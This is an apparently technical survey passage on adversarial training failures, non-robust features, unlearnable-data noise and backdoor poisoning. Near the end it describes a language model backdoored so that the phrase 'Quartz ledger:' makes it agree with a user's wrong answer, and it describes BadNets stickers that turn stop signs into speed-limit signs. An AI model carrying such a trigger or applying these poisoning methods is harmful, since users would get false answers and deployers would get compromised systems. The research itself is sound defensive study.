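Tramèr and colleagues studied an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the least-likely-class attack. The attack caused an error rate of 26.6%. When they used half the allowed perturbation on a random step and computed the gradient from there, the error rate rose to 64.8%. For an ordinary Inception v3 network, the same change raised it only from 69.6% to 80.0%. The attack with the random step also caused more errors than a two-step attack, which reached 58.3%, so a random direction was a better start than the network's gradient.

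Another of their tests distinguishes masking from recognition. If the network had only learned to recognise the perturbations, they should fool other networks as well as before. But a separate network, Inception v4, misclassified 31.1% of images with perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on an ordinary one, so training had weakened the attack itself. The training attack never used true labels, so masking doesn't require a leaked label.

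Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found label leaking in a network that had never trained on perturbations computed from the true labels. They trained the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using least-likely-class attacks. It scored 92.3% on clean test images and 95.2% on FGSM images with ε = 16, but only 9.2% against a multi-step attack with ε = 4. The FGSM test did use the true labels.

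Na and colleagues explained this by comparing the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at the attacked image. For perturbations between about 1 and 3 brightness levels, the two were slightly negatively correlated. Moving further in the original direction then lowers the loss, so a larger perturbation can help the network. They argued that this is a natural result of one-step adversarial training, but the effect is sometimes weaker. When Kurakin and colleagues tested an ImageNet network in the same way, its accuracy on FGSM images rose with perturbation size to 76.2%, just below its 76.3% accuracy on clean images.

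### How the two explanations fit together

A made-up example shows how bending the loss relates to recognising a label. Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" if a score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The clean image, of a cat, scores 0.1. The attack can move the image along a line, where t = 0 is the clean image and t = −1 and t = 1 are the furthest points the budget allows. The table compares three ways the score could change along this line.

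| Input | 0.1 + t | 0.1 + t − t³ | 0.1 + t − 2t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image (t = 0) | 0.10, cat | 0.10, cat | 0.10, cat |
| Full step with the label "cat" (t = −1) | −0.90, dog | 0.10, cat | 1.10, cat |
| Full step with the label "dog" (t = 1) | 1.10, cat | 0.10, cat | −0.90, dog |
| A fifth of the step with the label "cat" (t = −0.2) | −0.10, dog | −0.09, dog | −0.08, dog |

All three scores have the same slope at the clean image, so FGSM takes the same step in each case. If the score is a straight line, the attack succeeds. If the score bends moderately, the attack has no effect, and the output is "cat" whichever label the attack used. If it bends more strongly, the output always matches the label given to the attack, even if that label is wrong.

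Gradient masking alone corresponds to the moderate bend, for which the random-label test would find about 10% agreement. He and colleagues found over 90%, which suggests the stronger bend. Their account therefore describes an extreme form of gradient masking, in which the bend makes the label usable, rather than a competing explanation. But Tramèr and colleagues' results show that a network can reach the milder form without training on true labels.

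In both bent cases, a fifth of the step fools the classifier, but the full step doesn't. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed this in a collapsed network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the FGSM perturbation and rose again as the perturbation grew. Before the collapse, larger perturbations had always reduced accuracy more. A multi-step attack can stop at the most damaging distance, which explains why it succeeds where FGSM fails.

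They also trained a network on a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that sizes each perturbation to push the image just across the decision boundary. This network collapsed too, over about 30 epochs, but the full perturbation remained more damaging than a fraction of it. The attack failed because its perturbations had become too small. So a network can defeat a weak attack in ways other than the label-dependent response that He and colleagues found.

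### Bringing on the collapse with an easy feature

These experiments describe what a collapsed network does but not what starts the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the training images. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, a different one for each class:

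x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y, which raises or lowers each pixel by one unit, and β sets its strength. The researchers then trained networks on FGSM images with budgets of 4/255 and 6/255. At these budgets, FGSM training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images doesn't cause a collapse.

The network did not use patterns much weaker than the attack budget ε, and training went normally. It could rely on much stronger patterns even under attack. The collapse happened when the pattern's strength β was about equal to ε. A pattern of that strength predicts the label perfectly on clean images, but an attack can make it unreliable, so a robust network has to combine it with the content of the image.

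Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked whether a network used the pattern, the content or both by testing it on images without patterns and on images with the pattern of another class. Before the collapse, the FGSM-trained network used both. Afterwards, its accuracy dropped on both test sets, as it did for a network trained without attacks. A network trained on multi-step attacks kept using both pattern and content. They concluded that combining pattern and content requires a more sharply curved loss, and that this curvature eventually makes FGSM ineffective. Training then no longer stops the network from relying on the easy pattern alone.

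A further control supports this order of events. Researchers removed from each image whatever overlapped with the patterns, then added the patterns as before. The curvature stayed low, and the network didn't collapse under any combination of β and ε they tried. An easy feature therefore leads to collapse only if it interacts with the rest of the image, which would be hard to explain if the collapse depended only on the attack. It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary images. The curvature rises in a similar way when a network collapses on unaltered CIFAR-10, but researchers didn't plant the features there, so they can't remove them as cleanly.

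Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also called the perturbations after the collapse meaningless. They had found that the perturbations turned into fine-grained noise that no longer resembled the planted patterns, although the network relied on those patterns. This seems to contradict the random-label test, but noise can carry a label without resembling the patterns. Another study, by He and colleagues, likewise found that the channels responding most to FGSM images were ones that pick up fine detail. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered such detail out of CIFAR-10, training at 8/255 no longer collapsed, and accuracy against a multi-step attack was 47.0% instead of zero, but the filter didn't help at 16/255.

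### Does a collapsed network recognise only attacked images?

He and colleagues write that after self-fitting, a network can recognise only images that contain enough of this information from its own gradient. Their results at 8/255 contradict this restriction, because the collapsed network correctly classified 75.9% of clean images, which contain no perturbation. That was slightly more than before the collapse.

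The claim fits better at 16/255, where the random label determined the output over 90% of the time. They also describe clean accuracy as low after a collapse, especially at this budget. But Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 76.3% for a collapsed network at 16/255, compared with 68.0% for one trained on multi-step attacks. Their network and training procedure were slightly different, which may account for some of the disagreement. The random-label test shows that the perturbation outweighs the image when the two conflict, but the network may still be able to classify images without a perturbation.

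The loss of accuracy on clean images is clearer with sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels but may change them by any amount. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained one network on one-step attacks that could change up to 120 pixels. It correctly classified 32.5% of clean images and 67.6% of images in which the same kind of attack had changed up to 20 pixels. Its accuracy was zero against a strong combination of sparse attacks. The researchers attribute the poor clean accuracy to unstable training when attacks can change so many pixels, so self-fitting may not be the cause.

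### Remedies

The remedy that requires the least extra computation is to add random noise to the image before computing the gradient. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, plain FGSM training collapsed at budgets above 5/255, and training with a random start collapsed above 8/255. Random-start training usually clips the sum of the noise and the attack to the budget. When they left out the clipping, training worked up to 11/255, and accuracy against a strong multi-step attack at 8/255 rose from 43.6% to 47.6%. N-FGSM, a later method, also leaves the perturbation unclipped and uses stronger noise. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that it prevented the collapse even with planted patterns, if the noise was strong enough.

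Starting one-step attacks from a better point doesn't prevent collapse at every perturbation limit. He et al. started each one-step attack from the result of a seven-step attack, and the network still collapsed at a limit of 16/255. They concluded that the training loss also needs a term that directly discourages the network from using the perturbation.

GradAlign adds a term of this kind. It penalises a network if the gradient at an image differs in direction from the gradient at a random point nearby:

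penalty = λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

The random change η stays within the budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the example with cats and dogs, the slope of the strongly bent score is 1 at the clean image and −5 at the end of the budget, so the two gradients point in opposite directions and the penalty is large. For a straight line, the penalty is zero. When He and colleagues aligned the gradient at the clean image with the one at the FGSM image instead of the randomly changed one, the network still collapsed, apparently because it could also use the label in the FGSM perturbation to keep the penalty low. GradAlign prevents the collapse in many settings, but computing the extra gradients takes up much of the time that one-step training saves.

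Other methods act on individual attacked images. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, identifies abnormal adversarial examples, which are attacked images that fail to mislead the network. The full-step image labeled "cat" in the strongly bent example is one, because the attack raised its score from 0.10 to 1.10. Training on such images bends the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin reports that penalizing abnormal examples can stop this cycle and prevent the collapse. A second method in the thesis slightly changes the network's weights during training to disrupt the shortcuts that form during a collapse.

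As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, whose loss the network being trained can't change. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate from 40.8% to 34.0% under attacks transferred from networks not used in training. Multi-step attacks computed on the trained network itself remained about as effective as before.

Multi-step attacks can also miss a collapse, so remedies need careful testing. On larger ImageNet photographs with planted patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that PGD, a multi-step attack, failed to fool some collapsed networks. These networks weren't robust to AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including some that don't use gradients.

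By 2025, researchers had several working remedies for attacks that change every pixel slightly, but these didn't work for sparse attacks. Zhong and colleagues found that random starts didn't help and that GradAlign and adjustable step sizes were ineffective or insufficient. The one-step attack changed the wrong pixels, and adjusting the size of the perturbation couldn't correct that. With one standard training method, accuracy against strong sparse attacks was 0.0% when training used one-step attacks and 36.2% when it used 20 steps. They smoothed the loss by training on soft labels that spread some probability over several classes and by balancing the loss on clean images against the loss on attacked ones. This prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap to multi-step training.

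## Image classifiers trained on perturbations that predict the label

A network that has collapsed in one-step training predicts the label from the perturbation, which doesn't help on clean images because they contain none. Other perturbations can teach a network something that does help on clean images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. A network trained on it still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. By contrast, networks trained on unlearnable examples fail on clean images, even though the labels are correct and most of the perturbations are also faint.

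### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale it to have an average of zero and a variance of one. In a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

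E[ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, helps predict the label but loses its correlation with it under attack. Ordinary training does not distinguish non-robust features from robust ones, because both lower the loss. To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify images, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which only those features predicted the correct class.

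1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target class for each training image.
3. They perturbed the image with 100 steps of PGD so that the network would assign it to the target class. The budget limited the total change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2.3 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale.
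4. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class, trained a new network on the result in the ordinary way, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

One version used random target classes. The other used the next class on the list, so all cats were labeled "deer" and all dogs were labeled "frog". Both versions were repeated on Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs in nine groups.

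| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to compare with chance, since dogs alone account for 118 of the 203 original classes in Restricted ImageNet.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain real predictive signal. PGD changes an image so that it resembles the target class to a network, and natural images of that class share some of the same properties, although people can't see them. The networks also scored 55% (random) and 44% (next class) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately, so the signal was still predictive after a mild change of data source, as expected of a genuine feature.

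The accuracies in the table come from the end of training, not the best epoch. Ilyas and colleagues had no sound way to pick the best epoch, because held-out images from the perturbed set would have had the same misleading labels as the training images.

### Why moving every class to the next is the stricter test

With random targets, some of the signal may come from robust features. In a published exchange about the paper, Ilyas and colleagues gave an example. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by at most 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature averages zero within each label before the attack. Afterwards it averages +0.1 among images labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog". This correlation is weak but has the correct sign, and a network could learn the ordinary difference between cats and dogs from it.

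If every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog is relabelled "cat", the attack can't produce this effect. The feature is +0.9 for images labelled "dog" and −0.9 for those labelled "cat", so a network that relied on it would get every clean image wrong.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much robust features contribute to these results. He trained a linear classifier on only ten features, which came from another linear classifier and whose robustness he could verify by calculation. With the random-target data, the new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so robust features explain at least part of the 63.3% in the table. Their share could be larger, since a deep network can use many other robust features. With the next-class data, accuracy was 6.81%, which is below chance, and Goh found no sign that robust features had contributed.

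Ilyas and colleagues also used the next-class data to test what a network learns when the visible content and the perturbation disagree. A network that follows the content learns to call cats "deer", and would do well on test images whose labels have been moved in the same way. The trained network matched the moved labels on 16.2% of test images and the correct labels on 43.7%. As a control, they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations. These perturbations contained little signal about the target class, and a network trained on them matched the moved labels on 65.5% of test images and the correct labels on 5.8%. Small perturbations and moved labels are therefore not enough to make a network follow the perturbation instead of the content.

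*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the experiment without non-robust features, using a version with two classes, cats and guacamole. In this account, the network's decision boundary runs very close to the natural images, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the guacamole. The attack pushes cats down through the boundary and guacamole up through it. A second network then fits its own boundary to the displaced images, and the original cats, which lie above the displaced ones, end up on the cat side. With two classes, the second network labels any image "cat" if it doesn't label it "guacamole", but in CIFAR-10 it has to pick "deer" out of ten classes when given a clean deer image, after training on deer labeled only as "dog". It is less obvious how the geometry alone would explain that.

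### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Other perturbations fool a network without containing anything useful to another one. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, started from the suspicion that PGD picks up real properties of the target class along the way. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture bluer, and other networks also treat blue as evidence for planes. To avoid this, he minimised

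L(f, x, y_target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, and the fᵢ are ten other networks with the same design but different random starting points. The first term pushes f towards the target class. The second keeps the other ten predicting the correct class y with high confidence, which rules out changes that would also make them predict the target class.

Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks. The table shows results for a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel and a limit of 2.5 on the total change. The second limit is five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used. The last two columns describe a new network trained on the perturbed images.

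| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, pixel limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, pixel limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, total limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, total limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but the network trained on them learned the visible content and so failed on correctly labelled images. Fooling a network is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation contains a genuine feature. His attack may do slightly more than remove the useful signal, though, because its second term also rewards changes that make the correct class easier to recognise, which would strengthen the link between the visible content and the moved label. With PGD under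 the pixel limit, the network followed the content more often than the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse, so the balance depends on the details of the attack.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that such features exist and are partly responsible. They also took the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer as support for their view. They had earlier trained five network designs on the next-class data, and attacks computed on ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that learned most from it. Nakkiran's dataset fit the same trend.

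A second experiment by Nakkiran shows that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. The images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule is robust to changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. It then misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network had been robust after one epoch, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

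### Whether other learning methods can use the signal

Doing well on clean images may be too easy a standard for a genuine feature. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of learning, and they tested this on a different kind of dataset from the same paper by Ilyas and colleagues. To make it, one takes an unrelated image and alters it until a network's internal representation of it, g, matches that of a chosen training image x:

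minimise over x′ the distance ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

The altered image x′ then gets the label of x. If g comes from an ordinary network, x′ still looks like the unrelated image, and only non-robust features connect it with its label. If g comes from an adversarially trained network, robust features connect x′ with its label. Ilyas and colleagues made both kinds of training set from CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 87.7% accuracy on clean images with the set made using an ordinary network, and 85.4% with the set made using an adversarially trained one.

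Li and colleagues trained networks on robust and non-robust features, using labels and three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. One matches two altered views of the same image, another fills in masked patches, and the third removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and compared them to backdoor patterns, which also predict a label without meaning anything.

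The comparison with backdoors is imperfect because a backdoor pattern works on a test image only if somebody has added it, whereas these signals help on unaltered test images. The choice of methods may also have determined part of the result. A self-supervised method learns its representation without labels, so little in its training favors a faint signal over the image's much stronger visible content, which is unrelated to the label. Its failure shows that it doesn't find the signal, but doesn't establish whether natural images contain it.

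In another of their experiments, which doesn't depend on these datasets, attacks computed on one supervised network fooled supervised networks of other designs, but seldom fooled networks trained by another method, even when the design was the same. So supervised networks share a set of fragile features that networks trained by other methods mostly don't use. These features predict the labels of ordinary images, even in a new test set, but a network's use of them depends on how it was trained much more than its use of shapes or colours does.

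### The same perturbations with correct labels

Nakkiran noticed that the next-class experiment implies a way to poison data. A network trained on images such as a cat perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer" learns to call clean deer "deer". If every label is moved back one class, the perturbed cat gets its correct label, "cat", but the images stay the same. The network will therefore learn the same groups under new names, and will call clean deer "cat", clean cats "bird" and clean dogs "deer".

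By this argument, a network trained on correctly labelled images, each with an imperceptible change, should assign 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images to the class preceding the correct one. Nakkiran derived this figure from the earlier results and didn't run the experiment. Later work on poisoning confirmed that adversarial examples with correct labels can ruin a network if the attack runs for enough steps. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) recount in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that examples made with 20 steps of PGD failed to do this, while examples made with 250 steps succeeded.

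### Unlearnable examples

Data owners can use such perturbations to keep others from training on their images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that one company collected more than three billion face images for commercial recognition software without asking for consent.

A widely used method, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds error-minimising noise. An ordinary attack raises the loss on an image, and this noise lowers it:

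minimise over the perturbations δᵢ and the network f the average of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The data owner starts with a randomly initialised network and trains it for a few steps on the perturbed images. The owner then adjusts the perturbations, within a budget, so that the network's loss falls further. The two stages alternate until the loss drops below a chosen threshold.

The idea is that a network stops learning from an image once its loss is close to zero. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the score of the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. A network guessing among ten classes has p = 0.1 and a gradient of −0.9. If the noise raises p to 0.99, the gradient is −0.01, and the image itself contributes almost nothing to training. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise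 classified 24.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 91.5% for one trained on clean images.

### Noise that a linear model can sort

Researchers have devised several kinds of unlearnable noise with different aims. One kind maximises the trained model's error on clean images, another minimises the training loss, and a third consists of ordinary adversarial perturbations. Yu and colleagues looked for what these kinds have in common. They separated the noise from the images, gave each perturbation its image's label, and fitted simple models to the perturbations. The table shows how much of this training data the models could fit.

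| Data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial noise, no target class | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial noise, with a target class | 100% | 100% |

Two other methods also gave 100% in both columns. The noise is therefore linearly separable by class, or nearly so, meaning a weighted sum of pixel changes for each class can tell the classes apart. Clean images are far from separable in this way. A network trained on perturbed images can reach the correct label by learning either a simple rule about the noise or a complicated one about the picture.

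Yu and colleagues tested whether this property is enough to make data unlearnable by generating noise designed only to have it. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner for each class, and converted the points into faint image patterns that survive the usual cropping and flipping. This noise worked as well as the existing methods. Generating it for ImageNet took seconds, compared with dozens of hours for other recent methods.

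Synthetic noise of this kind is an artifact generated from random numbers, so it contains no information about cats or deer. Unlike the perturbations in the next-class experiment, it corresponds to nothing in natural images, and a network that relies on it has little information for classifying images without the noise.

Linearly separable noise is enough to make a dataset unlearnable, but *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) shows that noise without this property can also work, contrary to the common belief that unlearnable datasets depend on it. The paper also introduces Orthogonal Projection, a method that exploits linear separability when the noise is the same for a whole class. It recovers each class's noise pattern from the published images, after which a network can learn from the data.

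Liu and colleagues nevertheless think that linearity is close to the heart of the matter. They produce unlearnable noise with a linear classifier alone, by minimising

λ · L(f_lin(δ), y) + (1 − λ) · D( f_lin(x − δ), uniform )

where D measures how far the classifier's output for x − δ is from giving every class the same probability, and λ is 0.9. The first term makes the linear classifier recognise the class in the perturbation δ. The second makes the remaining image uninformative to it. The published image is x − δ, so a picture of a cat contains the reverse of what the linear classifier takes for a cat, and a network trained on such pictures learns the reversed relation.

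The noise for CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute to compute on one graphics processor, compared with more than 15 hours for one earlier method. Training on it lowered the accuracy of five network designs on clean images from about 90–94% to 12.8–20.3%. Networks trained on this noise or on older kinds of unlearnable noise behaved more like linear models than networks trained on clean data did. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why unlearnable examples work. Noise that isn't linearly separable could still make a network more linear, so their proposal doesn't contradict the counterexamples from 2023.

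### Swapping the perturbations on test images

A trained network doesn't necessarily use noise just because the noise is easy to sort. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) tested whether networks do use it, mainly on CUDA, a method that visibly blurs all images of a class with the same randomly generated filter. They also tested One-Pixel Shortcut, which sets one pixel the same way in every image of a class, and two methods that add fainter noise to the whole image, one using a sliding window and the other a grid.

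They trained a ResNet-18 on each kind of data, then tested it with the perturbation of each test image's own class, the next class, or a class drawn at random. A network that used only the perturbation would score 100%, 0% and 10%, respectively.

| Perturbation on the test image | Blur (CUDA) | One pixel | Sliding window | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of its own class | 93.2% | 86.3% | 100% | 99.99% |
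| Of the next class | 6.4% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Of a random class | 14.9% | 12.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The second row is the most informative because accuracy falls to almost nothing when only the artifact changes and the picture is as good as before. The first row alone would also fit a network that had learned to recognise the pictures. The random condition adds little for CUDA. One random draw in ten matches the image, so the expected accuracy is 0.1 × 93.2 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 15.1%, close to the measured 14.9%.

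Kim and Sandoval-Segura infer that the networks learned the class perturbation and no useful features. The test supports the first part, but the networks may also have learned useful features that the perturbation outweighs. With the blurred data, the wrong perturbation didn't always determine the prediction, and the network scored 23.3% on clean images, more than twice chance.

### What unlearnable images still teach

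"What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?" reports that networks trained on images with these perturbations can still often learn features that generalise to clean images. The low score on clean images is therefore partly due to how the network weights the features it has learned.

The perturbed images still contain the information needed to learn the task, since simple processing can make them usable. Kim and Sandoval-Segura sharpened each blurred training image with a slightly different random filter, which weakened the link between blur and class, and then kept only the lowest 30% of spatial frequencies, which carry the coarse detail. A network trained on the result scored 78.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 23.3% without the processing and 94.3% for a network trained on clean data. Keeping only the low frequencies, without sharpening, gave 37.5%, and random sharpening alone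 gave about 29%.

Error-minimising noise is even more fragile. When Liu and colleagues converted the training images to greyscale, the network reached 89.2% accuracy on clean test images. A network trained on clean greyscale images reached 88.8%, so the noise no longer protected the images. The network's shortcut evidently depended on colour, and the person training it could remove the shortcut without knowing anything about the noise.

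### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training offers a more general defence, at least against faint noise. Suppose the data owner has changed each clean image x by some δ within the budget ε, and the person training the network attacks the published image x + δ with the same budget. One of the changes the attack may make is −δ, which restores the clean image. The loss on the clean image can therefore never exceed the loss under the worst attack:

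L(θ, x, y) ≤ maximum over allowed η of L(θ, x + δ + η, y)

A network that keeps the right-hand side low on its training images must also do well on the clean originals, although it was never trained on them. Its performance on new images still depends on ordinary generalisation. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the guarantee is approximate too.

The argument fails when the perturbation exceeds the budget. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured the largest change to any pixel in each image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged it over all images. The average was 0.03 for error-minimising noise, 0.54 for the blur and 0.68 for One-Pixel Shortcut. A budget of 8/255, about 0.03, covers only the error-minimising noise. Adversarial training on the blurred CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy on clean images from 23.3% to 44.4%, well below what sharpening and filtering achieved.

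Adversarial training discourages a network from using any signal that a small perturbation can reverse. That includes planted noise, but also the fragile signals that Ilyas and colleagues found in natural images, which carry real information about the class. Their adversarially trained network scored 90.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.3% for their ordinary one. A developer who uses adversarial training because scraped images might contain unlearnable noise would have to accept some loss of accuracy, even if the images turn out to be clean.

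### How much protection remains in 2026

Liu and colleagues found that unlearnable noise, whichever method produced it, can't lower test accuracy much if only part of the training set contains it. The network can still learn what the classes look like from the unperturbed images. A backdoor trigger can work even when few training images contain it because the attacker adds it again at test time, but a data owner needs the network to fail on images with no added pattern. One person's protected photographs are therefore unlikely to do much harm to the accuracy of a network trained on a large scraped collection, though the network may still learn little from those photographs.

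Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works on unlearnable data and on machine unlearning, which removes information from a model after training. They write that unlearnable data is often fragile under common training methods and image alterations, and lacks strong guarantees. Some recent methods calculate an upper limit on the accuracy a network could reach, but the limit holds only for a limited set of networks, and a determined developer may find a more accurate one outside that set.

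Zhang and colleagues also call much of the protection shallow. Researchers usually measure a network's accuracy on clean images once, at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues then made small changes to the trained parameters and checked whether the missing knowledge came back. In experiments with images and text, they found that both unlearnable data and unlearning were prone to this kind of recovery. A low test score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing from the protected data.

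### What decides whether a learned pattern carries over

For two classes, let v(x) be the signal that a network has learned to read from the perturbations, with its sign chosen to agree with the training labels. Under the definition of a useful feature, how useful v(x) is on clean data depends on the correlation E[y · v(x)] over clean images with their correct labels.

If a pattern correlates positively with its training label in clean images, the network can still use it to classify them, as happened when Ilyas and colleagues labelled their perturbed images with the target class. For random synthetic noise the correlation is near zero, because clean images contain nothing like it, and the accuracy of a network that relies on such noise falls towards chance. In Nakkiran's poisoning argument the correlation is negative, because the signal exists in clean images but belongs to a different class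 from the one it accompanied in training.

The perturbed images in that argument are the same as in the next-class experiment, and only their labels differ. The outcome therefore depends on whether the pattern appears in clean images and whether those images belong to the class that the network learned to associate with it, not on the perturbation's size or its meaning to a person. How much accuracy the network gains or loses then depends on how heavily it weighs the pattern against everything else it has learned about the picture.

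## Models trained on data containing backdoor triggers

Unlike unlearnable noise, a backdoor trigger leaves a model's performance on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the answer agrees with the user. After training, the model still corrects a user who suggests Quito, but agrees with the user if the phrase comes first.

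Researchers describe such a model with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. A working backdoor in this example has a success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

### Why clean accuracy barely changes

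Suppose an attacker pastes a small red square onto 100 of 10,000 training images and labels all 100 "dog". A simplified network gives each class k the score

sₖ(x) = cₖ(x) + bₖ · t(x)

Here cₖ(x) is the evidence for class k in the rest of the image, t(x) is 1 if the square is present and 0 if it isn't, and bₖ is a weight that the network learns. Training adjusts this weight according to the gradient of the loss:

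∂L/∂bₖ = (pₖ − yₖ) · t(x)

where pₖ is the probability the network gives class k, and yₖ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others.

For the 9,900 clean images, t(x) is zero, so the gradient is also zero and these images never lower the weight. Suppose that the content of a poisoned horse picture favours "horse" over "dog" by 5 points. If these are the only two plausible classes, the network starts with a probability of 0.007 for "dog", and the gradient is −0.993, close to the largest possible magnitude. Training therefore raises the weight for "dog" quickly. Once the weight reaches 10, "dog" leads by 5 points on the poisoned horse, with a probability of 0.993. On a clean horse, the extra term is zero and "horse" still leads by 5.

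The backdoored network also has to learn what horses and dogs look like, because 99% of its training images contain no other clue to the label. It processes clean images normally. A network doesn't have to learn what the animals look like when an artifact runs through the whole training set. Dolatabadi and colleagues found no trace of a clean test image in the intermediate layers of networks trained on unlearnable examples.

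The backdoored network would score slightly higher than a clean one on a test set held out at random from the poisoned data, because about 1% of the test images contain the square and are labeled "dog".

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration in *BadNets*. They considered a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it does well on a private set of clean images. In their first experiment, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an MNIST digit, where clean digits are always dark. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. On images with the pixel, the networks gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time.

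They then trained a detector for American traffic signs to read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

| Sticker | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |
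| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |

Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They say average accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, which is true for two of the three stickers. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attack's target class, fell further, by 3.6 to 12 points, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

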